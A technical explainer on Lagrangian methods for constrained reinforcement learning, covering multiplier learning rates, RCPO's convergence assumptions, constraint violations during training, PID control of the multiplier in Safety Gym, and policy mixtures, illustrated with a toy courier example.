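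Dividing by $1+\lambda$ limits the size of the policy updates. Without it, a large multiplier produces large gradients, which can destabilise learning. The division does not change which policy is best at a given $\lambda$. It turns the objective into a weighted average, in which reward and cost each have half the weight at $\lambda = 1$ and reward has a tenth at $\lambda = 9$.

Chen and colleagues show that the right learning rate for the policy depends on the multiplier. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated car with $\lambda$ fixed, and compared policy learning rates of 0.0006 and 0.0003. The higher rate worked better at $\lambda = 1$ and the lower one at $\lambda = 5$. They also derive a rate proportional to $1/(L_R + \lambda L_C)$, where $L_R$ and $L_C$ measure how quickly the gradients of reward and cost can change. When $L_R = L_C$, the rate is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda)$.

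The initial multiplier matters most early in training. If it starts at zero, the agent at first learns as if there were no constraint. If it starts too high, the agent may learn to avoid cost by doing almost nothing, and so earn little reward. No initial value suits every task, because the optimal multiplier depends on the units of reward and cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, $\lambda$'s starting value and $\eta$ must also be 10 times larger to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues propose rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this change, training on a simple navigation task was nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. Without it, the runs differed greatly.

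Published settings vary widely. The table includes SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another software library.

| Implementation | Initial $\lambda$ | Learning rate $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues, grid world | 0.6 | 0.000025 |
| Tessler and colleagues, simulated robots | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| SafePO | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 1 | 0.035 |

The learning rates are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on the units of cost and on the optimiser. SafePO's documentation gives the example of an average cost of 50 under a limit of 25. The plain update would raise $\lambda$ by $0.035 \times 25 = 0.875$. But SafePO uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so the first update raises $\lambda$ by only about 0.035. It would do the same if the cost were 500. If the excess stays roughly constant,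 $\lambda$ takes almost 30 updates to reach 1.

A bound by Chen and colleagues shows why $\eta$ can be both too small and too large. After $K$ updates of a single multiplier that started at $\lambda_0$, the best dual value found so far differs from the optimum by at most

$$\frac{(\lambda_0 - \lambda^*)^2}{2\eta K} + \frac{\eta\, G^2}{2} + \bar\varepsilon.$$

$G$ is an upper bound on the difference between cost and limit, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average amount by which the policy falls short of the best Lagrangian value at each multiplier. The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because the multiplier needs many updates to get from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda^*$. The second term grows with $\eta$, and more training doesn't reduce it. Stooke and colleagues observed this second problem with a simulated four-legged robot. At $\eta = 0.1$ the multiplier swung between extremes, and although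 costs responded quickly, the robot earned less reward than at $\eta = 0.001$.

The cost estimate is also noisy. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots on batches of 30,000 steps, with 1,000 steps per episode, so each estimate came from about 30 episodes. If episode cost has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5. A policy with a true expected cost of 22 would appear to exceed a limit of 25 in about 29 per cent of batches. Over many updates these errors partly cancel, except near $\lambda = 0$, where the floor stops underestimates from lowering $\lambda$ while overestimates can still raise it.

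Rare harms are harder to estimate. If the limit on the probability of failure is 0.01 and the policy's true probability is 0.02, about 55 per cent of 30-episode batches contain no failure, and the multiplier falls after each of these batches. It still rises on average, because a batch with a failure raises it by more than a batch without one lowers it. Tessler and colleagues set such a limit in a grid world where a rover must avoid rocks, and ran 1,024 episodes for each evaluation because performance was noisy.

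With several constraints, each cost needs its own critic and multiplier. The multipliers interact, since raising the multiplier for one harm may push the agent towards another. OmniSafe's documentation lists difficulty with multiple costs among the method's problems. Ray and colleagues avoided this difficulty by counting every unsafe interaction equally and putting one limit of 25 on the total. A single limit makes training easier, but it allows 25 collisions with fragile objects as readily as 25 steps in a hazardous area.

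### From Borkar's actor-critic to RCPO

The theory behind these algorithms predates their use with deep networks. *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) combined a learned policy (the actor), a critic and a multiplier. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) describes Borkar's method as the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs. Borkar proved that it converges as the number of steps goes to infinity, when costs are long-run averages and the policy and values are stored in tables.

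*An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) replaced the tables with parametrised functions and allowed several constraints on discounted costs. Bhatnagar and K. Lakshmanan did the same for average costs in 2012, and tested the algorithm on a routing problem. A later paper in this line, *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025), includes an algorithm with a separate multiplier for each constraint.

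RCPO brought the approach to deep networks. Tessler and colleagues wanted to handle constraints such as a limit on average torque or on the probability of a crash, which do not have the discounted form that a critic usually learns. RCPO therefore uses the discounted cost as a proxy when training the policy and critic, but updates the multiplier using the constraint the designer specified. PPO-Lagrangian often has a similar mismatch. Spoor and colleagues set a cost limit for the whole episode but discount costs by a factor of 0.99 per step when they estimate advantages, so a cost 300 steps after an action has only about 5 per cent of its full weight.

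Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots that had to keep average torque below 25 per cent. Three of the final policies met the limit, and the other three used between 25.2 and 26.7 per cent. A fixed penalty did not transfer between robots. With the penalty fixed at $\lambda = 0.1$, the humanoid used 28.5 per cent torque, while the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, used 13.9 per cent and earned almost no reward.

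### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem for RCPO describes what happens if training never stops. Let $\theta_k$ be the policy's parameters at step $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ and $\eta_k$ be the learning rates for the policy and the multiplier. Leaving the critic aside for now, the updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_{k+1} &= \Gamma_\theta\bigl[\theta_k + \alpha_k \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k,\lambda_k)\bigr],\\
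\lambda_{k+1} &= \Gamma_\lambda\bigl[\lambda_k + \eta_k\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\bigr],
\end{aligned}
$$

where the gradient and the cost may be noisy estimates. The projection $\Gamma_\theta$ moves parameters that leave a fixed bounded region back to its nearest point, and $\Gamma_\lambda$ keeps the multiplier between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$. The proof also needs bounded noise and bounded returns.

The learning rates must satisfy

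$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \eta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \bigl(\alpha_k^2 + \eta_k^2\bigr) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\eta_k}{\alpha_k} \to 0.$$

The infinite sums let the updates travel any distance, however bad the starting point. The finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The last condition makes the multiplier learn ever more slowly relative to the policy. For example, $\alpha_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta_k = 1/k$ satisfy all three, and after 100,000 steps the multiplier's learning rate is a hundredth of the policy's. If the algorithm also trains a critic, the critic has its own learning rate and must learn fastest.

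This separation of speeds lets the proof treat the multiplier as constant while the policy learns, which works if the policy settles at each fixed multiplier. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) makes this requirement explicit for a related algorithm by assuming that each multiplier leads to a unique policy parameter that varies continuously with the multiplier. The courier example violates this assumption because the best probability of going fast jumps from 1 to 0 as $\lambda$ passes 1.

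The proof then considers the multiplier, treating the policy as if it had already converged. Here Borkar used the envelope theorem from economics, which says that when the policy maximises the Lagrangian, a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian's value. The algorithm can therefore find the slope of the dual function from the current cost alone, without working out how the policy would respond to a change in the multiplier. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh's proof in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014), which Tessler and colleagues follow, extends the argument to functions with corners. The idealised path of the multiplier spends no time at a corner unless the corner is the optimum, as it is for the courier.

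A gradient method may still stop at a local optimum that violates the constraint, so Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the cost $J_C(\theta)$ is feasible. If the policy remains above the limit, the multiplier keeps rising until cost dominates the objective. The policy then approaches a local minimum of cost, which by assumption satisfies the constraint. For this argument they let $\lambda_{\max}$ be infinite. The version with a critic instead requires every local minimum of the discounted cost to satisfy the original constraint.

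The torque limit is a favourable case, since a robot that applies no torque is at a minimum of both costs and is feasible. But it is easy to construct a problem where the assumption fails. Suppose a robot has stopped in a hazardous place, where it will incur a cost of 1 if it stays. It can leave in two moves, which brings the cost to 0, but if it stops after the first move the cost is 3. If it makes the first move with probability $x$ and then the second with probability $y$, its expected cost is

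$$J_C = 1 + x(2 - 3y).$$

When $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, no small change brings the cost below 1, so staying there is a local minimum of the cost. This violates a limit of 0.5, and raising the multiplier only strengthens the incentive to stay.

### What the theorem concludes

Under these assumptions, the policy and the multiplier converge with probability 1 to a fixed point $(\theta^*, \lambda^*)$ with

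$$\lim_{k\to\infty} J_C(\theta_k) = J_C(\theta^*) \le d,$$

provided cost varies continuously with the parameters. In other words, for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some step $K$ after which every iterate has a cost of at most $d + \varepsilon$. The theorem gives no bound on $K$, which may differ from run to run.

The theorem also does not bound how many iterates before $K$ violate the constraint, or by how much. An algorithm could run the most dangerous available policy for a million steps before starting these updates, and the theorem would still hold. Even after $K$, the costs may stay slightly above $d$ forever as they approach it. Stooke and colleagues note that because the multiplier must change slowly, many iterates may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

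The final policy may also not be the best feasible one, because the fixed point is only a local solution. Tessler and colleagues write that stricter assumptions, such as convexity, might guarantee the optimum but do not hold in practice.

Some later results also give a convergence rate. Panda and Bhatnagar prove that an algorithm with a linear critic needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to make the squared gradient of the Lagrangian at most $\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold takes roughly 300 times as many samples. An unconstrained actor-critic algorithm has the same rate, so adding the multiplier does not slow convergence by this measure. But a small policy gradient does not imply a low cost, because if $\lambda = 0$, the policy gradient is also zero for an agent that has maximised reward and ignored every hazard.

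### Which assumptions deep networks fail

Practical learning rates usually break the conditions. Spoor and colleagues keep $\eta$ at 0.035, so the sum of its squares is infinite. The ratio $\eta_k/\alpha_k$ could then go to zero only if the policy's learning rate grew without limit. Tessler and colleagues reduced $\eta$ in their robot experiments, but with a decay factor of $1 - 10^{-9}$, which lowers the rate by only 0.1 per cent after a million applications. If training continued forever, this decay would also make the sum of the learning rates finite, breaking the condition that it be infinite.

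PPO-Lagrangian approximates the separation of speeds by giving the policy many gradient steps for each multiplier update. These steps rarely find the best policy for that multiplier, partly because PPO limits how far the policy can move. Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier may therefore drift away from $\lambda^*$ even if it starts there.

Deep networks also lack a unique solution for each multiplier. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the parameters but not the policy. Solutions for the same multiplier can also differ in safety. Spoor and colleagues trained ten agents on a running task with the same fixed multiplier, chosen for a cost limit of 400, and the final costs had a mean of 284 and a standard deviation of 428.

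No general theorem guarantees that a neural network critic converges. Tessler and colleagues argue that the critic converges because each ideal update brings its predictions closer to the true values. This holds when the critic stores its predictions in a table, but fitting a neural network to those updates can undo the improvement.

The assumption about local minima is the hardest to check, since a designer would have to know every local minimum of the cost over the network's parameters. If the assumption fails, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may converge to an infeasible policy. The constraint then acts only as a penalty whose weight cannot exceed $\lambda_{\max}$.

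## Why the limit is broken while the multiplier is being learned

A Lagrangian agent exceeds its limit during training for two main reasons. The multiplier usually starts too low, and under the standard update only excess cost can raise it. Later, even when the multiplier is near the right value, it changes too late because it responds to past costs, so cost can swing above and below the limit.

The Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, so Chow and colleagues looked for algorithms that keep every iterate feasible. A follow-up paper, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), traces the violations to the multiplier. The objective always encourages safety, but the best policy for the current value of $\lambda$ may be unsafe.

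### The start-up debt

Under the standard update, a round with cost at or below the limit cannot raise $\lambda$, and a round above the limit raises it by exactly $\eta$ times the excess. Writing $\lambda_k$ and $\pi_k$ for the multiplier and policy in round $k$, and $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, this means

$$\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k \;\le\; \eta\,\bigl[J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+ .$$

Adding up $T$ rounds and dividing by $\eta$ gives

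$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \bigl[J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+ \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta}.$$

The left-hand side is the positive-part violation, the total excess over all unsafe rounds, without subtracting the slack in safe ones. Any run that raises the multiplier from $\lambda_0$ to $\lambda_T$ has a violation of at least the right-hand side, which we call the start-up debt. If no round exceeds the limit by more than $G$, at least $(\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta G)$ rounds are unsafe.

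The derivation uses only the multiplier's update, so a better network or policy optimiser does not lower the bound. It also assumes that the algorithm measures cost exactly. With noisy estimates, the bound applies to the measured excess, and a batch that overestimates the cost can raise the multiplier without any real violation. With Adam, which rescales each step, the multiplier's rise depends more on the number of unsafe updates than on the size of the excess.

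The sum also understates the harm because it counts the average cost per episode only once per update. If each update uses 30 episodes, the agent's total excess cost is about 30 times the sum.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same relation with a separate multiplier for every state. While the constraint is active, the violation in a state equals the change in that state's multiplier divided by the step size, which here is a penalty factor. The violation therefore shrinks as the penalty factor grows, and the algorithm adjusts the factor during training to make up for the multiplier's delayed response.

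### The courier's training run

The courier goes fast with probability $p$, under a limit of 0.2. Suppose the courier finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, taking the slow route if there is a tie. The multiplier starts at 0, and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Round | $\lambda$ before | Best route | Cost minus limit | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 0.8 | 0.08 |
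| 2 | 0.08 | fast | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| … | … | fast | 0.8 | … |
| 13 | 0.96 | fast | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 14 | 1.04 | slow | −0.2 | 1.02 |
| 15 | 1.02 | slow | −0.2 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.00 | slow (tie) | −0.2 | 0.98 |
| 17 | 0.98 | fast | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 18 to 21 | 1.06 falling to 1.00 | slow | −0.2 each | 0.98 |
| 22 | 0.98 | fast | 0.8 | 1.06 |

The first 13 rounds are all unsafe, each at five times the limit. Their total excess is 10.4, which equals the multiplier's rise divided by the step size, $(1.04 - 0)/0.1$. From round 17 onwards, the run repeats a cycle of one unsafe round and four safe ones.

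The average cost over a cycle is 0.2, as the constraint requires. After 1,000 rounds the courier has gone fast in 210 of them, so the average over the whole run is 0.21 and still falling towards the limit. But the positive-part violation has reached 168 and rises by 0.8 every cycle. No policy in the run has a cost of 0.2, because under each one the courier either always goes fast or always goes slowly.

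A smaller learning rate increases the total violation at the start of training. With $\eta = 0.01$, the courier needs 125 unsafe rounds, with a total excess of 100, before the first safe one. The same five-round cycle then follows. Shrinking $\eta$ gradually during training would bring the multiplier ever closer to 1, but the policy would keep switching between the two extremes.

### Reducing the debt

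A larger learning rate reduces the debt. With $\eta = 1$, the courier's first stretch lasts only two rounds, with a total excess of 1.6. The convergence theorems above require the multiplier to learn more and more slowly relative to the policy, but practitioners tend to do the opposite. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) compares the default settings of three reference codebases. The multiplier's learning rate was 117 times the policy's in two of them and 167 times in the third. The effective ratio is lower because the policy takes many gradient steps for each multiplier update. Baelde attributes the choice to the long constraint violations that a slow multiplier causes.

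A fast multiplier lowers reward. Stooke and colleagues observed this with their four-legged robot, whose multiplier swung too widely for steady learning.

Another option is to start the multiplier high. If $\lambda_0$ is at least $\lambda_T$, the bound falls to zero. But the designer rarely knows the right value, and an overestimate can be slow to correct. A courier who starts at $\lambda_0 = 2$ with $\eta = 0.1$ goes slowly for 51 rounds, giving up 10.2 units of reward that a feasible policy could have earned. This correction takes about four times as long as one starting from 0, because each safe round lowers $\lambda$ by 0.02 while each unsafe round raises it by 0.08. After that, the cycle of one unsafe round in five begins anyway.

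A high initial multiplier also does not make the first policy safe. Stooke and colleagues began all their runs with randomly initialised networks, and a random policy may run into hazards however large the penalty, because it has not yet learned to avoid them.

Starting from a policy known to be safe deals with that problem, but the courier must still exceed the limit to raise the multiplier to its optimal value. Suppose the courier starts at $p = 0$ with $\lambda = 0$ and improves gradually. While cost is below the limit, the multiplier stays at its floor of zero, so the updates only pursue reward. The courier then crosses the limit with all of the violation needed to raise the multiplier still to come. A safe start helps much more if the multiplier also starts near its optimal value, which requires knowing that value.

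Achiam (2021) writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the Lagrangian method's characteristic oscillations would disqualify it in settings where a single violation could be catastrophic. In optimisation theory, an algorithm whose iterates all satisfy the constraints is called a feasible method. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) note in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that Lagrangian approaches are generally not feasible methods, and they judge success by whether the constraints are satisfied in the limit or at the end of a fixed training budget.

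### Why cost swings around the limit

The courier in the table jumps between extremes because each round uses the best policy for the current multiplier. Practical algorithms change the policy only slightly each round, but their costs can still oscillate. Platt and Barr explained this in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988) by writing the two updates as a single equation from mechanics.

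They minimise a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. In the present setting $x$ holds the policy's parameters, $f$ is $-J_R$ and $g$ is $J_C - d$. An inequality constraint follows the same equations for as long as the multiplier stays positive. In continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change and $\alpha$ for the speed of the multiplier, the updates are

$$\dot x = -\nabla f - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\, g(x).$$

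Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot x + A\dot x + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring force, which pulls the policy back towards the limit in proportion to its distance from it. The middle term is friction, which comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The first term is inertia. The spring force directly changes the policy's velocity, not its position, so a policy moving towards higher cost keeps moving until the multiplier has risen enough to stop it.

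Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. In this notation, the total energy is $\tfrac12|\dot x|^2 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} g^2$, and it falls at the rate $\dot x^\top A \dot x$, where $A$ acts as friction. Without friction, the energy never falls. If $A$ is positive definite, so that there is friction in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, the oscillations die out and the system settles at a point that satisfies the constraint.

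The courier has no friction. Reward and cost are both straight lines in $p$, so $A = 0$ and the equations reduce to

$$\dot p = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha(p - 0.2), \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \ddot p + \alpha(p - 0.2) = 0.$$

As long as $p$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ stays positive, the pair $(p, \lambda)$ circles the solution $(0.2, 1)$ forever. If it starts at $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the probability of going fast swings between 0.1 and 0.3, so the policy is unsafe half the time even though $p$ averages exactly 0.2 over each cycle.

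Platt and Barr saw the same behaviour in a decoding problem with a linear objective, where their basic method oscillated without damping. Adding a quadratic penalty on the constraint fixed this. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough, and anything from 0.02 to 2 worked.

### Integral control

In each oscillation, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. It rises for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when cost has come back down to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes cost well below the limit. While cost stays below the limit, the multiplier falls, and it reaches its lowest point just as cost rises through the limit again and a new violation begins.

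Engineers know this pattern from integral control, in which a controller sets its output by adding up past errors. For example, if a heater's power increases whenever a room is too cold and decreases whenever it is too warm, the heater reaches full power just as the room reaches the right temperature, and the room overheats. Stooke and colleagues observed the 90-degree lag when training a four-legged robot with deep reinforcement learning under a cost limit of 200, and they describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

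Discrete updates can make the swings grow. Suppose that both variables update at once, each using the other's old value:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta_\pi(1 - \lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(p - 0.2).$$

Every step multiplies $\eta(p - 0.2)^2 + \eta_\pi(\lambda - 1)^2$ by $1 + \eta_\pi\eta$, so the courier spirals outwards, whatever the learning rates, until it reaches a boundary. When both rates are 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and is about 37 per cent wider than the one before. If the updates alternate, with the second using the new value from the first, the path stays bounded, as Sohrabi and colleagues note for problems of this type. Most Lagrangian implementations alternate, which prevents the outward spiral but does not bring the courier any closer to the solution.

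Curvature in the objective can turn the spiral inward. Baelde analyses a single-parameter model in which the objective has curvature $\kappa$ and cost changes by $c$ per unit of the parameter. Simultaneous updates converge only if $\eta c^2 < \kappa$, so they cannot converge for the courier, where $\kappa = 0$. Updates that do converge still oscillate on the way if the ratio $\eta/\eta_\pi$ exceeds $\kappa^2/4c^2$. With $\kappa = c = 1$ and a ratio of 100, close to the default settings above, each swing is about three quarters as large as the last.

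Published learning curves can hide these swings when they average several runs. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height under a limit. The average looked stable because the runs swung at different times. Within a single run, the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the constraint, and lying on the ground, which earned no reward for walking.

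Dual restarts keep the multiplier from staying high for too long by resetting it to zero as soon as the policy is strictly below the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues argue that this does not suit constrained problems in general, because noise or a temporary dip can make a constraint look satisfied when it still needs a positive multiplier. For the courier in the table, the first safe round, round 14, would reset $\lambda$ to zero. Another 13 unsafe rounds would follow before the next safe one, so the courier would go fast in 13 of every 14 rounds.

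### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy from control engineering. A PID controller adds two terms to the integral: a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. After measuring cost $J_k$ in round $k$, their method computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
I_k &= \bigl[I_{k-1} + (J_k - d)\bigr]_+,\\
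\lambda_k &= \bigl[K_P\,(J_k - d) + K_I\, I_k + K_D\,[J_k - J_{k-1}]_+\bigr]_+.
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, called gains, set the strength of each term. When $K_P = K_D = 0$, the formula reduces to the ordinary update with $K_I$ in place of $\eta$.

The integral term $I_k$ is the running total of past excess. It lets the multiplier stay positive once cost equals the limit and the other two terms are zero. The total is floored at zero because a long safe period could otherwise make it negative and delay the response to the next violation.

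The proportional term raises the price as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes the addition as soon as cost returns to it. For the courier, adding $\beta(p - 0.2)$ to the multiplier changes the equation of motion to

$$\ddot p + \beta\dot p + \alpha(p - 0.2) = 0,$$

where $\beta$ corresponds to $K_P$ and $\alpha$ to $K_I$. The new middle term is the friction that the courier lacked. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, each peak above the limit is about an eighth of the one before, and once $\beta$ reaches $2\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about 0.63, the oscillation disappears. Achiam shows that a quadratic penalty with an ordinary multiplier produces the same policy updates as proportional and integral control together, so Platt and Barr's cure was in effect an early version of this one. *SPPID* (2026) extends the connection to full PID control.

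The derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is rising, even if cost is below the limit. The term is zero when cost is falling, so it never slows an improvement. In the courier example, a derivative term without this one-sided rule would act like extra mass, slowing the rise in cost but also making the proportional term less effective as friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

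The proportional term has to be strong enough to shrink the swings. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that for some problems it is not enough to make only one of the two updates "optimistic", which means adding the latest change in the gradient to the gradient itself. For the multiplier, an optimistic update amounts to proportional control with $K_P = K_I$. In the courier's simultaneous updates, a proportional term of that size only roughly cancels the outward spiral, and the swings shrink only when $K_P$ is larger than $K_I$. Moskovitz and colleagues make both updates optimistic.

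### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move around an arena and incur costs by touching hazards. They added the controller to PPO and compared it with the ordinary Lagrangian update on four tasks.

| Robot and task | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 25 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 50 |
| Four-legged robot, reaching goals among more hazards | 50 |
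| Four-legged robot, pressing buttons | 200 |

On each task they tried five values of $K_I$, from 0.0001 to 1, with $K_P$ set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They measured safety by summing the excess above the limit across all training iterations, so safe iterations could not offset unsafe ones. This makes the test more informative than comparing final policies.

The ordinary update produced oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. On the goal task with the four-legged robot, raising $K_I$ made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but reward fell at the highest values. With proportional control, most of the oscillation fell to the noise level for every $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for every $K_I$ below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total excess over the limit on all four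 tasks when $K_I$ was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated, and adding proportional control made little difference.

The benefit was therefore partly that more settings worked. But on the four-legged goal task, proportional control also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any $K_I$ tested. On the button task with the same robot, a controller with $K_P$ and a moderate $K_I$ of 0.001 held the multiplier fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning the task at every iteration.

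Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the button task. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the point robot's limit from 10 to 35 partway through training. With derivative control, cost rose more gradually towards the new limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to react.

In Baelde's model, a higher $K_I$ weakens the damping, yet the swings in Safety Gym vanished as $K_I$ rose. The courier's equations explain part of this conflict. If the multiplier starts a given distance from 1, the swing in $p$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so a faster multiplier produces smaller swings, though it does not stop them. Baelde conjectures that a high $K_I$ also makes the system's natural frequency too high for policy changes to excite, but has not tested this.

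### What damping leaves unsolved

PID control does not reduce the minimum violation that accumulates while the multiplier is being learned. When training converges with cost at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term $K_I I$ must equal the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. $I$ increases only when cost exceeds the limit. If $I$ starts at zero, the total excess over the limit, with no offset for updates below it, is therefore at least $\lambda^*/K_I$, the same bound as before.

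The proportional term changes how the excess over the limit builds up, but not its total. Suppose the courier starts exactly at the limit, with $p = 0.2$, an empty integral term, $K_I = 0.1$ and $K_P = 2$. In continuous time, the probability of going fast climbs to about 0.67 and then declines towards 0.2 without oscillating or dropping below it. After 50 units of time it is still about 0.24. Every policy after the start is therefore unsafe, even though the learning curve looks well behaved. The total excess is 10, and a higher $K_P$ would lower the peak and lengthen the decline without changing that total.

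Noise limits how quickly the controller can respond. The proportional and derivative terms pass errors in the cost estimate straight to the multiplier, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both. Their proportional term keeps 95 per cent of its previous value at each update, so its information is about 19 updates old on average. Their derivative term compares costs 15 updates apart. Both choices bring back some of the delay that the extra terms were meant to remove.

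The gains also need tuning. *CSPO* (2026) describes the additional settings as a trade-off for reduced oscillation, and *LOCU* (2026) calls choosing them a practical bottleneck. *LOCU* tested PID control on a task with several constraints, using gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range of settings, around $K_I = 0.001$, kept costs fairly stable near their limits. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint may therefore not hold when one policy update affects several costs at once.

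The right multiplier may also keep moving as the policy learns or the environment changes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID control with a controller that estimates these disturbances from the cost signal and compensates for them. Baelde studied a changing environment in a one-step task where the cost of an action rose and fell in a regular cycle. The policy learned from a critic trained on old data, while the multiplier responded to the latest costs. In 29 of 50 runs, the multiplier locked into a large swing at half the frequency of the cost cycle. Adding a proportional term cut this to 2 of 50 runs, but the multiplier still followed the cost cycle. At the frequencies where locking was common, the agent recovered at most a quarter of the lost reward. Giving the critic the current phase of the cycle prevented locking in all 75 runs.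 Average cost stayed within the limit throughout, so the harm in this task was lost reward.

Every term in the controller depends on costs the agent has already incurred. The derivative term can act before cost reaches the limit, but only if cost rises gradually. Once the courier's original run settles into its repeating cycle, four rounds with no cost separate each unsafe round from the next, so a derivative term would detect no rise before the next unsafe round.

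## What the convergence guarantees cover: averages, final policies and cumulative violation

The standard theorems for primal-dual methods bound the average cost over training, which may differ greatly from the cost of any one policy. The courier's five-round cycle, for example, meets the limit on average even though one of its five policies has a cost of five times the limit. Researchers have since tried to prove the stronger results that the last policy is nearly feasible and that the total violation during training stays small even when it is calculated without letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones.

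### Why the average obeys the limit

Write $x_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the amount by which policy $\pi_k$ exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy has slack. Each update adds $\eta x_k$ to the multiplier, and the floor at zero can only leave the multiplier higher. If it starts at zero, then after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} x_k \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T}{\eta T}.$$

The average excess therefore shrinks towards zero or below as long as the multiplier stays bounded. The Slater condition keeps it bounded if the algorithm finds the best policy for each multiplier. Once $\lambda$ exceeds the largest possible difference in reward divided by the strictly feasible policy's slack, any policy over the limit scores worse than the strictly feasible one, so the best policy is under the limit and the multiplier falls.

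A similar argument covers reward. The best policy at $\lambda_k$ has a Lagrangian of at least $F(d)$, the reward of the best feasible policy, so $J_R(\pi_k) \ge F(d) + \lambda_k x_k$. Squaring the multiplier's update gives $\lambda_{k+1}^2 \le \lambda_k^2 + 2\eta\lambda_k x_k + \eta^2 x_k^2$. If $G$ is the largest possible size of $x_k$, summing over all rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} J_R(\pi_k) \;\ge\; F(d) - \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

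For the courier, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $G = 0.8$, the average reward is at most 0.032 below the best feasible reward. Methods that improve the policy only slightly each round have similar bounds, with an extra term for the policy's own learning. None of these bounds restricts the cost of an individual policy.

### Running a mixture

An operator can deploy the average by storing every iterate and picking one at random at the start of each episode. The expected cost of this mixture policy is the average of the iterates' costs, so the bounds above apply to it. After 1,000 rounds of training, the courier's mixture selects "always fast" with probability 0.21 and "always slow" otherwise.

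The random pick matters most when episodes are long. Suppose the courier makes ten deliveries a day under a limit of 2 on the day's expected cost, and picks a policy each morning. On 21 per cent of days the courier goes fast on all ten deliveries, and the day's cost is five times the limit. A courier who instead chooses before each delivery, going fast with probability 0.21, has the same expected cost but goes fast on all ten deliveries on only about one day in six million. If the operator picks one policy and keeps it for good, there is a 21 per cent chance that the courier always goes fast. Lu and colleagues call mixtures dangerous because a single sampled policy may violate the constraints badly. Mixtures also require storing every iterate, which takes a lot of memory when each one is a neural network.

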